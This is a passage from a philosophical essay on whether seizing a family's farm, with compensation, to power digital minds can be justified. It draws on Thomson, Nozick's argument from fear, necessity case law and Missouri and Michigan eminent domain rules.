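- *The Aggravation Principle:* if X has a claim that Y do something, the claim is more stringent the worse Y makes things for X by not doing it.
- *The Comparison Principle:* one person's claim is more stringent than another's if and only if infringing it would make things worse for its holder than infringing the other would for its holder.

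Under Thomson's Tradeoff Idea, the more stringent a claim is, the larger the gain from infringing it must be. Thomson calls this idea "grossly oversimple" and applies it only when no third party has a claim that bears on the act and no comparable gain can be produced without infringing someone's claim.

These principles suggest an argument for premise 1, although Thomson does not make it herself. Suppose losing the farm would make the family worse off by 100 units, and the payment would make them better off by 80. With payment, the taking leaves them worse off by only 20. If a claim's stringency depends on how badly off infringing it leaves the holder, payment makes the family's claim less stringent, and a smaller gain to the digital minds is enough to override it. The authority would need only the gain that could justify an unpaid loss of 20.

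Thomson comes closest to this conclusion when she discusses conflicts of claims. Suppose someone has to infringe one of two claims and could compensate only one of the holders. It may then be right to infringe the claim of the holder who can be compensated, and pay later, even if that claim is the more stringent of the two. Here the possibility of payment affects which act is permissible. But unless the digital minds have claims of their own, the authority faces no such conflict, because it can avoid infringing any claim by leaving the farm alone.

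The argument also has a gap, because the Aggravation Principle concerns how bad Y makes things by infringing the claim, whereas paying is a separate, later act. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, gives reasons for counting the later act. In one of his cases, the only way to save two people from broken arms has the side effect of breaking an innocent person's arm. He presumes this is normally impermissible, but thinks it might become permissible if the victim will receive $200,000. He compares the payment with a natural benefit. If a poison caused brief, severe pain but also added ten years to the victim's life, we would count those years in deciding whether the harm was proportionate to the good it did. He thinks a payment we are 70% likely to make should count as much as an equal benefit the poison is 70% likely to cause.

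Bazargan-Forward argues that if we know we will culpably fail to pay, the infringement is worse from the start and harder to justify. On this view, premise 4 affects how hard the taking is to justify, as well as whether the family ends up with a debt to collect. An authority with a record of not paying would therefore need a larger gain to justify taking the farm than one that had set the money aside.

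Linda Eggert disagrees in *Compensation and the Scope of Proportionality* (2022), according to the abstract on PhilArchive. She denies that the prospect of payment can make a disproportionate harm proportionate. She holds that a harm weighs more if no payment could adequately make up for it, and that failing to pay is a separate wrong. The main disagreement is whether planning to pay can change what an authority may do. Bazargan-Forward's view implies that it can. On Eggert's view, two authorities that differed only in their plans to pay would cause the same loss, and the one that did not pay would commit a further wrong.

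Even Bazargan-Forward thinks payment can never reduce the weight of a harm to zero. He accepts the political theorist Robert Goodin's objection that a victim may be indifferent between being harmed and paid and being left alone, but the choice is still hers. Without some such limit, the argument from stringency would let the slightest gain justify a taking whenever *p* equals *h*, because the owner would be no worse off. The Bullingdon members could then wreck a restaurant for a moment's amusement as long as they paid in full. Part of the force of the owner's claim must therefore come from the authority to decide, which no payment reduces.

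Another difficulty is how to measure *h* and *p*. Thomson treats what is good or bad for people as objective, so people can be wrong about it. On her measure, a payment could make the family's claim less stringent even if the family believed it left them worse off. Premise 3 is more demanding because it requires a payment that is sufficient by the family's own ranking.

### Large numbers of small gains

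Thomson also restricts how the gain may be distributed. She thinks it would be impermissible to kick a man to give tiny satisfactions to a vast number of people, however large the total. Under her High-Threshold Thesis, someone may infringe a claim only if at least one person would gain enough to justify the infringement alone. It follows that nobody may kill one person to save five others, or even billions, because saving one would not justify the killing. She accepts the thesis but doesn't rely on it in later arguments, because some people think that very large numbers matter. She says even they need some limit, because preventing minor headaches, however many, could not justify killing someone.

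If the thesis is true, copying digital minds does not strengthen the case for taking the farm, as Kiesewetter's view of ordinary benefits also implied. Speed could still matter, because one very fast mind might gain enough experience to meet the threshold alone. Payment could also help by reducing how much that mind must gain.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect. Thomson suggests counting chances of benefits, which she calls advantages, and measures each one by multiplying the size of the benefit by the increase in its probability. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that a digital mind would enjoy anything, powering it would count as a tenth of the full benefit. Philosophers also disagree about whether vast benefits can override rights or whether only averting disaster can.

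### Transplant with a payment

In Thomson's Transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man has the right blood type but declines to give up his organs. The surgeon could cut him up and save all five. Thomson takes it as given that the surgeon may not do this, and holds that any moral theory must accommodate that judgment.

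Suppose the surgeon promises the young man's family $50 million. The operation seems no more permissible than before. The argument from stringency is consistent with this, because the young man holds the claim and would be dead when the money arrived. He might have been glad to make his family rich, but nothing could compensate him for losing his life. The case therefore doesn't settle whether payment makes a taking easier to justify when the claim holder survives to receive it.

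Another of Thomson's examples tests this better. One of the five patients, Bert, needs only a kidney, and the young man could live with one. Thomson holds that the surgeon may not take a kidney against the young man's will, although Bert would lose far more by dying. Suppose the surgeon would pay the young man so well that his life went better overall. It seems he may still refuse. If the stringency of his claim depended only on how his life went overall, a large enough payment would make the operation permissible. Similarly, Thomson believes people ought to give blood, but denies that this makes it permissible to take it from them by force.

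Property may be different. Suppose a wildfire is approaching two neighbors' barns, and a fire crew can save them only by knocking down a third barn, whose owner is away. Destroying her barn looks unfair if she will get nothing, but it is much easier to defend if the two neighbors will build her a new one. Payment seems to make the difference here, perhaps because it makes the owner's loss smaller, as the argument from stringency implies, or because we assume that an owner who was going to get a new barn would have agreed. Only the first explanation still applies if she is at home and tells the crew to leave her barn alone. Some people would still side with the crew, and others would think she is entitled to keep the barn she has. The farm family is in her position, because they too have said no.

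### Comparing the cabin with the farm

The backpacker may break into the cabin partly because his life is in danger, he has no alternative, he cannot reach the owner, and the owner's loss is small and temporary. Payment can affect only the owner's loss. If no one is in danger, an alternative exists, or the owner has refused, payment does not change that.

The cabin's owner soon gets the cabin back with minor damage, but the family would permanently lose their home and livelihood. By Thomson's principles, the family's claim is far more stringent from the start, so even a payment covering most of their loss could leave them worse off than the cabin's owner would be with no payment.

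The backpacker has to act without an answer from the owner, but the authority asked the family and they refused. A refusal does not always settle the matter, since Frederick thinks an owner who is at home must let the backpacker in. But the backpacker would die outside, so the weight of the family's refusal depends on whether the digital minds are in comparable danger.

In the example, no other site is suitable, but the authority may still have alternatives. The backpacker needs shelter that night, whereas the authority may be able to wait for new power plants or run the minds more slowly. A mind in secure storage does not suffer while it waits.

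### What the law of necessity permits

Two American cases about boats in storms show how courts have treated some of these features. In November 1904, according to his complaint, Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a sudden storm endangered them. He tied his sloop to a dock on Henry Putnam's island. Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, destroying the boat and injuring the family. Munson (1908), in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, wrote for the Supreme Court of Vermont that necessity can justify entering another person's land, especially to save life. The court let the suit proceed. A jury later found for Ploof, and the court affirmed the judgment in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910).

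Under *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a person in danger who saves their own property by damaging someone else's must pay for the damage. During a storm, the crew of the Reynolds kept the ship tied to a dock, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the ship battered the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) held the shipowner liable for the damage, which a jury put at $500, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. Judge Lewis dissented, arguing that people who build docks and contract to moor ships there accept the risk of such damage. His reasoning would not help the authority, since the family never agreed to accept such a risk.

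In both cases the storm provided the justification. Ploof was entitled to tie up his boat without offering money. The Supreme Court of Minnesota said that a starving man who takes food would have to pay for it once he was able. If payment helped justify taking the food, a penniless man would have less right to take it than a rich one. This is good evidence that in emergencies compensation only repairs the loss. Neither court had to decide whether payment can help justify a taking when there is no emergency.

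Someone who destroys another person's property out of necessity does not always owe compensation. Munson cites *Mouse's Case*, an old English decision about a ferry caught in a storm, in which one passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the boat. The judges held that this was lawful and that the casket's owner had to bear the loss, unless the ferryman had overloaded the boat, in which case the owner could recover from him. In the case about the Reynolds, the Supreme Court of Minnesota distinguished the facts before it from those in which the owner's property is part of the danger. That distinction would explain why the casket's owner got nothing, because its weight helped to endanger the boat. The family's farm endangers nobody, so an authority that took it would be in the same position as the owner of the Reynolds.

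The amount due may depend on whether the taking was wrong. *Responsibility and Compensation Rights* sets out the view that someone who knowingly violates a right owes compensation for all the resulting harm. Someone whose intrusion was not wrong owes compensation only for harm she is responsible for, which excludes harm she could not reasonably have foreseen. Since the authority can easily foresee that the family will lose their home and income, it would owe compensation for those losses whether or not the taking was wrong.

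### Minds that face deletion

The best reply on behalf of digital minds is that some of them could be in the backpacker's position. Suppose the minds already exist on equipment that loses its contents without power, they have no backups, and the supply is failing. An outage would end them permanently. If they have good lives ahead of them, each would lose about as much as a person who dies, so one mind's loss might meet Thomson's threshold. The danger would then justify using the family's power, and payment would repair the family's loss afterwards.

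This reply does not require the minds to have a claim to be saved, and Thomson would deny that they have one. She considers another of the surgeon's patients, Alfred, who needs a heart. If Alfred had a claim to be saved, it would be as stringent as the young man's claim not to be killed, since each stands to lose his life. It would then be permissible for the surgeon to flip a coin to decide between them, but it plainly isn't. Still, a need can make an act permissible even when the one in need has no claim to be saved. On Thomson's view, the sick child has no such claim, and the parent may still cross the neighbor's land.

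An emergency justifies only what is needed to end it. Ploof claimed a right to stay at the dock only while the storm lasted. Preserving stored minds should take much less power than running them, so the danger of deletion might justify using some of the farm's electricity until someone could make backups or connect another supply. It would not justify taking the whole farm permanently to run as many minds as possible.

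The minds in the original farm case are harder to classify because they are in storage and nobody is about to delete them. If they could run somewhere else next year, they resemble a hiker waiting safely in the valley. If the farm is the only place they could ever run, storage may be little better for them than deletion, since without it they will never experience anything again. Even then there is no deadline, so the authority has time to keep negotiating and look for other sources of power.

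Minds that no one has created yet are unlike the hiker, because nobody loses a life or waits in storage if the authority leaves the farm alone. The Tradeoff Idea weighs what is good for some people against what is good for others, and it is unclear how to apply it to beings who will exist only if the taking goes ahead.

As with Lomasky's thrill-seeker, it counts against the makers of the minds if they caused the emergency by creating more of them than they could power. Thomson thinks the surgeon in Transplant may not cut up the young man even if he caused his patients' organ failure himself, hoping to inherit from them, and now regrets it. But she also holds that people's need has the same moral force whether nature or a villain caused it, so the makers' fault does not weaken the minds' own case. Under *Mouse's Case*, passengers on an overloaded ferry could still throw the casket overboard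 to save their lives, but its owner could recover the loss from the ferryman. This suggests that if the makers had overloaded their power supply, they should compensate the family.

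## Nozick's argument from fear

Each case so far has concerned a single taking, of a cabin, a dock or a farm. An authority that took property for digital minds would probably act under a standing rule that covered every owner, including the many who never lost anything. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that a rule of this kind can be objectionable because it frightens people, even if every victim receives full compensation.

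### Two opposite questions

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around an area that others may not enter without that person's consent. Entering the area is a boundary crossing, such as hitting someone or driving off in their car. Nozick asks why we should ever prohibit crossings without consent, instead of allowing them on condition that the victim receives compensation. He also asks why we don't prohibit them all. By prohibiting an act he means punishing people who do it, not just charging them for the damage.

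Even a system that allowed every boundary crossing with compensation would have to punish people who crossed and then avoided paying. Suppose a thief gains $1,000 if he gets away, loses $3,000 in compensation and costs if he is caught, and has a 20% chance of being caught. His expected gain is $800 and his expected loss is $600, so he can expect to profit from stealing. Nozick sets this problem aside by supposing that victims can always collect. In a note, he imagines a central computer that moves money from the wrongdoer's account to the victim's, with no possibility of refusal.

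Nozick has two main objections to a world in which people do as they like to one another and every victim ends up no worse off. The first is that the person who crosses the boundary would keep all the gains from a forced exchange. The second is that people would be afraid.

### The broken arm

In Nozick's example, X hears that Y slipped outside someone's house, broke an arm, sued and collected $2,000. X may well think Y was lucky, because $2,000 completely covers the injury. Then a stranger tells X, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises $2,000 if he does it and nothing if he doesn't. Nozick expects X to spend the month jumping at noises. X would suffer the same injury as Y and receive the same sum, but he has to wait without knowing whether it will happen.

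Making the attacker pay extra for his victim's fear raises two problems. Where the law permits assault with compensation, people fear assault by anybody, so the particular attacker did not cause his victim's fear, and it is unclear why he should pay for it. Most of the frightened people would also receive nothing, because they never become victims. If a thousand people fear an attack and ten suffer one, the other 990 live with the same fear and go uncompensated. Nozick thinks this gives the public a legitimate interest in prohibiting assault altogether.

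Nozick contrasts the arm with a car. If someone told him that his car might disappear in the next month, and that he would receive full compensation for the car and the inconvenience, he would not spend the month nervous. He uses this contrast to distinguish private wrongs from public ones. A wrong has a public component if people fear it even when they know they will receive full compensation. Otherwise it is private, and only the injured party needs compensating.

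Nozick considers whether attackers could get around the argument by paying their victims immediately and bribing them to keep quiet, so that no attack made anyone else more afraid. He replies that people would still know the system allowed such attacks, and that without reports of them, people could not estimate their own chances of being attacked.

Alternatively, an attacker might announce his plans and pay everyone whom the announcement frightened, whether or not he attacked them. Hardly anyone could afford this. Even if someone could, people would worry about announcements they had missed, and nobody would owe them for that worry, because no particular announcement caused it. Nozick admits that fears of this kind may be too faint to justify a prohibition. He adds that the announcer might owe each person the price they would have demanded beforehand. That price would be almost impossible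 to work out later, because fear looks very different in hindsight.

X's fear is puzzling because full compensation leaves X no worse off by X's own ranking, and Nozick thinks X would still be afraid if the stranger offered $500 more than that. Worry that the stranger will go too far doesn't fully explain the fear, since X would also dread a machine that reliably broke one arm and did nothing else. Nozick concludes that people can fear part of a package whatever they think of the whole. For example, X can prefer a broken arm plus $2,500 to an ordinary month and still dread having the arm broken.

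The fear argument is therefore independent of premise 3, which concerns only how the owners rank the whole outcome. An authority could satisfy that premise for every owner it dealt with and still leave many people anxious. The argument assumes that having to pay compensation would not deter enough attacks to put people at ease. That assumption is safe for takings on behalf of digital minds, because premise 2 requires a very large gain to the minds, and an authority acting for them would rarely find the owner's loss too expensive to cover.

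### Other reasons, and the crossings Nozick allows

Nozick adds several reasons more briefly. A system that lets people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation uses the victims as means. People are worse off knowing that they are used this way and that others may arbitrarily upset their plans. Some injuries may be beyond compensation. And a person who crosses a boundary first and learns what he owes later may find that he cannot pay.

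These reasons might seem to justify prohibiting every crossing without consent, but Nozick thinks that would go too far. People with the best intentions would live in danger of punishment for accidents. Society would also lose the benefits of valuable acts that affect people whom nobody can identify or reach in time. One of his examples is a man partway through six months in a monastery, where he has taken a vow of silence and given up business affairs. Nozick would therefore allow some crossings with payment, under roughly these conditions:

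- Getting consent beforehand is impossible or very costly, for some reason other than the victim's refusal to give it.
- People who expect full compensation do not fear the act.
- The benefits are great, and not merely a little larger than the costs.

Nozick does not present this as a finished principle. He rejects the most efficient policy as too permissive, because it would allow any unfeared crossing whenever negotiating beforehand cost even slightly more than compensating afterwards. But he also says that "great enough" benefits are little help as a standard unless society has some way to decide which benefits qualify.

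Taking the farm fails the first condition because the family has refused, so Nozick would prohibit it even if nobody feared such takings. Someone who accepts premise 1 must reject this condition, since premise 1 allows takings from owners who have refused. The argument from fear could still persuade them, because it rests on the interests of everyone who lives under the rule and does not require that a refusal be decisive.

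### Whether Nozick contradicts himself

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Eric Mack argues that chapter 4 weakens the rights that Nozick defends elsewhere. Mack thinks Nozick presumes there that a right is only a claim to compensation for any loss that crossing it causes. Nozick then has to treat most rights as if they required consent, because of fear and other complications. But in chapter 7, Nozick defines a property right in a thing as the right to decide what happens to it. He objects there to seizing the fruits of people's labor and never hints that compensation would make this acceptable. Mack adds that payment may offset a person's loss of welfare but not the wrong of using that person.

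If chapter 7 is right about property, premise 1 is false. If rights are instead as Mack reads them in chapter 4, the farm family's protection depends on complications such as fear, and an authority that could remove those complications could take the land.

One explanation for the shift is that always requiring consent would forbid too much. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories that makes people's skin itch slightly once a year. If every unwanted effect on someone's body required permission, most industry and transport would have to stop. Sobel thinks Nozick's main response was a policy of "cross and compensate", under which people may plan to cross a boundary so long as they compensate adequately.

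A defender of Nozick can reply that he examined this policy and declined to adopt it. Nozick himself objects that it uses people as means, and he does not settle which boundary crossings to allow. He later relies on a narrower principle about risk. If people forbid an epileptic to drive in order to protect themselves, they must compensate him for the disadvantage. This principle governs what people may do to someone whose activity endangers them. The farm endangers nobody, so the principle would not help the authority.

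Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, also denies that Nozick lets payment excuse every apparent violation. But he thinks Nozick has given up the traditional view of natural rights, because even the narrower principle permits some crossings that people could have refused and did refuse. He quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who held that a price makes an exchange permissible only if the other party agrees to it, and that compensation does not make aggression permissible. Warren also reports a more conciliatory suggestion from Mack, that Nozick starts with rights as claims to compensation and then argues that they should work as boundaries in most situations. That reading removes the contradiction, but it makes the argument for boundaries depend heavily on fear and the other complications, and fear depends on facts about human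 psychology that could change.

### Fear as a foundation

Nozick sees this difficulty. He asks whether people who grew up amid frequent, unpredictable attacks would be terrified or would accept the danger as part of normal life. If they would get used to it, he concedes, fear is not a very deep explanation of why we prohibit assault. In a note he suggests an intermediate possibility, that for each particular fear some social environment could remove it, but no environment could remove all fears together.

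Nozick asks whether someone who endangers others could hand out tranquilizers instead of compensation. If fear were the only objection to compensated assault, a safe and effective tranquilizer would answer it. Yet breaking the arms of calm people still seems wrong. Similarly, an authority could answer the argument from fear by training people from childhood not to mind losing their homes, but that would give nobody a better reason to accept the takings. Fear is therefore at most one reason for prohibiting an act, and we need the complaint about using people as means to explain what is wrong when nobody is afraid.

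Others think the argument prohibits too much. Warren quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who warned that if people's fear of "risky" activities can justify force, it can justify any tyranny. Warren agrees that Nozick has no principled way to limit such exceptions. Nozick can partly answer that an act must cross someone's boundary before we consider prohibiting it, so a shopkeeper's fear of a new competitor is no reason to prohibit the competition. This answer doesn't help much with acts that only risk crossing a boundary, which were Rothbard's target, but it works well for takings. Seizing a farm from an owner who has refused to sell certainly crosses a boundary, so a prohibition based on fear would apply where the owner already has a right.

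### Demoralization costs

The law of takings has a counterpart to Nozick's argument. In a 1967 article on just compensation, the legal scholar Frank Michelman introduced the idea of demoralization costs. These include the distress that uncompensated losers and their sympathizers feel when they realize that nobody will pay. They also include the production lost when these people, and onlookers who think they could be next, become less willing to work and invest.

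Michelman compared demoralization costs (*D*) with two other quantities. Efficiency gains (*E*) are the amount by which a project's benefits exceed the losses it inflicts. Settlement costs (*S*) are the time, effort and resources needed to reach settlements generous enough to prevent demoralization. On the utilitarian version of his test, the government should drop the project if *E* is smaller than both *D* and *S*. Otherwise it should go ahead, paying compensation if *S* is less than *D* and not paying if *D* is less than *S*. Suppose a project has efficiency gains of $10 million and demoralization costs of $4 million. If settlement costs are $1 million, the government should build and compensate the owners. If they are $6 million, it should build without compensating them.

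Michelman and Nozick both count the distress a taking causes people who lose nothing, but they disagree about whether compensation prevents it. Michelman's onlookers are upset because someone else went unpaid, so a reliable practice of paying reassures them. Nozick's onlookers are afraid even though they know they would be fully compensated. For holdings that resemble the car, only Michelman's kind of distress is a concern, and compensation prevents it, but for holdings that resemble the arm, some fear remains however promptly the government pays.

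Michelman's test would give the farm family little protection. If premise 2 is right about how much digital minds gain, *E* will probably exceed the smaller of *D* and *S*. The test would then allow the taking and determine only whether the authority should pay compensation. Nozick's argument can support prohibiting takings outright, but only those that people would dread.

### Savings and homes under a standing rule

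Following Nozick's method of imagining the wait, suppose a saver learns that the authority may take her savings next month and will fully compensate her if it does. Taking her savings would be pointless if the authority paid her an equal sum of money on the same day. It would have a reason to take them only if it paid later or in another form, such as shares in a growing digital economy. She might then worry that the payment would arrive late or lose its value. These are worries that the compensation will not be full, but Nozick's argument assumes that it will be.

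On that assumption, losing savings seems much more like losing the car than like breaking an arm. Few people are attached to particular dollars. Someone who keeps savings in case of illness might fear even a short gap before compensation arrives, but immediate access to credit would remove most of that fear. Taking savings would then be a private wrong in Nozick's sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack similarly concludes that a state may tax people and compensate them with protection if rights are as chapter 4 presumes and people do not fear the tax.

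A letter about a home would be more alarming. The homeowner might expect to be just as well off in the end and still dread parts of the eviction, such as the last night in the house or an officer at the door. Nozick warns that people who expect compensation may fear more than physical pain. They may also fear humiliation and disgrace, and eviction can involve both. Eviction is probably less frightening than assault, because the owner can prepare for it and nobody attacks her body. But she would live with the possibility for as long as the rule lasted, and it would make long-term plans for the house less secure.

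Delsia Bare's fear of eminent domain in Kentucky is slight evidence that owners dread such takings even though the law entitles them to payment. We can't tell from her case which kind of fear she felt, since she may have expected the payment to be too low.

Homeowners already live under eminent domain, and most of them do not seem to worry about it. This is an objection to the argument from fear, but Nozick can explain it, because he notes that a low enough probability may dissipate a fear. If the government takes one home in 10,000 each year, a household has about a 0.5% chance of losing its home over 50 years. At one in 100 each year, the chance is about 39%. These rates are illustrative, but growing demand from digital minds could raise the real rate. Nozick also observes that people may fear a large number of acts even when each one carries too little risk to worry them, so the program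 as a whole might frighten everyone.

People also tolerate some risks because they benefit from imposing similar ones. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each would gain the same freedom. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, criticizes Nozick for treating risky acts in isolation when, in ordinary life, everyone both creates and bears risks. Eminent domain has some of this reciprocity, because a family that could lose its house to a road also drives on roads. A rule that allowed human homes to be taken for digital minds would lack this reciprocity unless humans shared in what the minds produced.

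A single public authority could nevertheless do more about fear than Nozick's attackers could. Everyone would know whose rule had caused the fear, so it would be clear who should pay for it. The authority could publish the sites it wanted decades ahead, which would reassure most owners and show which ones still had reason to be afraid. If digital minds made the economy vastly richer, the authority could perhaps compensate everyone who was afraid, which Nozick dismissed as too expensive for almost anyone.

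It could also exempt homes. If fear were the only objection, a rule limited to savings, vacant land and commercial property might answer it. The farm includes both kinds of property, since the family lives there and the authority wants the site for its power supply. Leaving the family their house and some land around it would remove much of what they and other farmers feared, but the family would still have refused to give up the rest.

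## Whether owners are due a share of the gains

Nozick's other main objection to compensated boundary crossings is that the taker keeps all the gains, and it applies even when nobody is afraid. If he is right, premise 3 of the argument for taking the farm sets too low a standard for compensation, since a payment could leave the owners no worse off and still be too small.

### Dividing the surplus

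Suppose the least an owner would accept for a field is 100 and the most a buyer would pay is 10,000. (The owner's minimum is hard to measure, but assume it is known.) At any price *p* between these figures, the owner gains *p* − 100 and the buyer gains 10,000 − *p*. Together they gain 9,900, which economists call the surplus. Full compensation sets the price at 100, so the taker keeps the whole surplus. An equal split would set it at 5,050. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick points out that letting people take things for full compensation has the same effect as requiring every sale to be at the price most favorable to the buyer. He says nobody has produced a reason for doing that.

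The idea of compensation does not determine which price is right. To compensate someone is to make good a loss, and any price of at least 100 does that for the owner. Choosing among these prices requires a theory of fair exchange, and Nozick thinks nobody has an acceptable one. He mentions game theorists' attempts to model arbitration between two parties. In the best-known model, by the mathematician John Nash, the right price maximizes the product of the two gains, (*p* − 100)(10,000 − *p*). That price is 5,050 if each extra dollar is worth as much to each party as the one before. If the owner's benefit instead grows with the square root of *p* − 100, because each extra dollar matters less to her, the price falls to 3,400. It is not obvious why she should receive less for that reason.

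### Market compensation

Nozick calls the price the parties would have reached by negotiating beforehand "market compensation". He thinks the best way to discover this price is to let them negotiate, and that any other method would be highly inaccurate and cumbersome. One difficulty is that the lowest price an owner will accept depends on what other people would pay. If she knows that a second buyer would offer 6,000 for the field, she will not sell it for 100, and a taker who pays her only 100 leaves her worse off. To work out her loss, an official would have to separate her own liking for the field from her knowledge of other people's offers. Nozick says nobody has yet shown how to do this.

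He also considers a compromise in which takers pay the market price when they use something as a resource, but only full compensation when they damage it as a side effect. He rejects it because places to dump side effects have a market price too. If a computing center's cooling fans made a neighbor's house unpleasant to live in, the center would in effect be using the neighbor's land as a place to dump its noise.

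If the farm family is holding out for a better offer, market compensation is the price they would have settled for. If they would have refused any price, there is no market compensation to calculate. Real negotiations are also a weaker guide to market compensation when the buyer can take the land anyway. Guidelines issued by the government of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu put the price of privately negotiated land purchases on par with the compensation for compulsory ones. Prices reached under such guidelines are poor evidence of what owners could have obtained if they had been free to refuse.

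### Sellers who get no share

Later in the same chapter, Nozick decides that some sellers should receive none of the surplus. Suppose a man plans an ugly building next to a woman's house solely so that she will pay him to abandon it. She would be better off if he had nothing to do with her, and he would not have made the plan if he couldn't charge her to drop it. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, explains that an exchange must meet both conditions to count as unproductive in Nozick's sense. Nozick thinks the buyer in such an exchange can fairly pay compensation and no more, or nothing if the seller is due nothing.

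Blackmail is his main example. He applies a similar limit to an author whose research turns up an embarrassing fact about someone. If leaving it out would cost her $5,000 in royalties and that person would pay $200,000 for her silence, she may charge only $5,000.

Nozick's rule for the epileptic driver, which he calls the principle of compensation, can require even less, because it covers only disadvantages relative to the normal situation. Suppose the driving ban costs the man $2,000 a year in taxi fares and rules out a driving job that pays $5,000 a year more than his next-best job. Full compensation would be $7,000 a year. Nozick holds that someone who loses only his most profitable option is not disadvantaged in this sense, so the people who banned the man from driving may owe him only $2,000 a year.

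These rules conflict with the spirit of the argument about the surplus. There, Nozick leaves the price to the parties because nobody else can say what is fair, but when he discusses blackmail and risk, he sets it himself, at or below the seller's loss. He tries to reconcile the two positions by limiting the argument about the surplus to cases where each party benefits from something productive that the other does.

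Rabinowitz finds this boundary arbitrary. Nozick lets a neighbor who sincerely wants to build an eyesore charge the market price for not building it, but he limits the author to her lost royalties. In both cases the buyer would be better off if the seller did not exist, and neither seller made their plan in order to be bought off. Rabinowitz says Nozick never explains why the two sellers should receive different amounts.

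Nozick's test is also hard to apply to land. He asks whether the buyer would be as well off if the seller did not exist, or existed but had nothing to do with the buyer. If the family existed but had nothing to do with the authority, the authority would not have the farm, so selling it would be productive. If the family had never existed, the land would still be there and might have been free to use. By that comparison, the family contributes only what it has added, such as buildings and drainage. The exchange still wouldn't be unproductive, because the family keeps the farm to live there, not to sell it. A speculator who bought the farm only to make the authority pay for it would be much closer to the blackmailer.

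Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, draws a distinction that may explain why Nozick gives two answers. A choice-protecting right forbids an act unless the holder consents, while an interest-protecting right forbids it only when it is against the holder's interests. If property rights protect interests, full compensation is enough because it removes the harm, but if they protect choices, market compensation makes more sense because it approximates the terms the owner would have chosen. Vallentyne says Nozick assumes rights protect choices and never considers the alternative. Nozick therefore needs a special reason to limit some people to payment for their losses, and he offers the unproductivity of what they sell as that reason. Wysocki rejects it, arguing that whether an exchange is productive makes no moral difference, so libertarians should permit blackmail that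 involves no fraud.

### Arguments for and against a share

The gain requires both the minds and the owner's farm, since the farm alone would produce only crops and the minds would stay in storage without it. It therefore seems unfair for one side to keep the whole gain.

Giving the owner a share of the gains might also show respect for her control over her land. An owner who can refuse to sell can insist on part of the surplus, and a taking at full compensation removes that bargaining power along with the land. A share gives her roughly what the power was worth. But if she wanted to decide what happened to her land, no payment lets her do so. Respect for her control is therefore at least as good a reason not to take the land as it is to pay more for it.

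The most practical argument for giving owners a share is that it can remove buyers' financial reason to take what they could buy. A buyer who can take the field for 100 has no reason to offer 5,000, so a taking should cost at least as much as a purchase. But it shouldn't cost too much, because an owner who expected 9,000 from a taking would refuse to sell for 5,000.

Most of the surplus may come from the taker's needs or powers, which is one argument against giving owners a share. Suppose the backpacker in Feinberg's cabin case would pay $2 million to survive the storm, and does $500 of damage. An equal split of the surplus would require him to pay $1,000,250, which seems absurd. The Minnesota court likewise made the owner of the Reynolds pay $500 for the damaged dock, not a share of the ship's value. A property owner seems to have no claim to profit from someone else's desperation in an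 emergency. The family's case for a share is therefore weak if the digital minds would otherwise face deletion. It is much stronger if the minds are safe in storage, but then the case against taking the farm at all is also much stronger.

A large share also rewards luck. Suppose two families have worked equally hard on similar farms, and years ago a utility happened to run its main power line to only one of the farms. The family there could receive a fortune and its neighbors nothing. This is a reason to doubt that the family deserves the surplus, but it doesn't show that the taker deserves it. An essay on the blog Surely Some Mistake? (2003) argues that Nozick's theory of property, once he discards what he cannot reconcile with its basic commitments, gives neither party to an exchange a right to more than the minimum that would induce them to take part. On that view, the owner of the field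 has no right to more than about 100, but the buyer has no automatic right to the other 9,900 either.

Finally, the digital minds can't use whatever the family receives, and their welfare also counts. If the authority had to give the family half the power it gained, it might have to leave half the minds in storage. This is a serious objection to an equal split, but a much weaker one to a share of 0.1%.

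### What the law pays

Courts usually set damages by the claimant's loss, but for some wrongs they can make the wrongdoer surrender the profit instead. Someone who wrongfully took the field would then keep none of the surplus. Nozick notes that under retributive theories, punishment similarly removes any ill-gotten gains left after the wrongdoer has compensated the victim. If taking the farm is permissible, the authority's gains are not ill-gotten and this reasoning does not apply. Even if the taking is wrong, much of the gain may be happy experiences that the minds have already had and nobody can take back. Nozick suggests counterbalancing such gains, but here that would mean making the minds worse off for something they did not do.

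Eminent domain law also generally compensates owners for their loss, measured by market value. Some legislatures add a fixed premium. The Constitution of Michigan (1963), in *Eminent domain; compensation*, requires at least 125% of market value when the government takes someone's principal residence. According to the Mackinac Center's *Michigan Constitution of 1963 / Article X § 2*, 80% of voters approved this rule in November 2006. The center, a Michigan think tank, interprets it as an attempt to pay for the subjective value that people place on their homes. On that reading, the extra 25% covers a loss that market value leaves out, and is not a share of the taker's gain. The Michigan Legislature limited the premium to cases where the government takes the house itself or leaves the lot smaller than the local minimum.

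Missouri's rules are more generous to farmers. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Just compensation for condemned property, amount* (2023) entitle owners to the highest of three sums that applies to them:

- the market value;
- 125% of market value, if the taking is of a homestead;
- market value plus "heritage value", if the same family has owned the property for at least 50 years and can no longer use it in substantially the same way.

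The Missouri Revised Statutes set heritage value at 50% of market value. A separate rule requires most electric companies to pay 150% of market value for farmland on which they build power plants. St. Louis County argued in court that just compensation meant only market value. According to the law blog Inverse Condemnation, Missouri's highest court replied that the constitution sets a minimum, which the legislature may exceed. Missouri's *House Bill No. 1622*, introduced for the 2026 session, proposed an extra 1% of the market value of farmland for each year of family ownership, so a family that had owned its farm for 80 years could receive 180% of market value.

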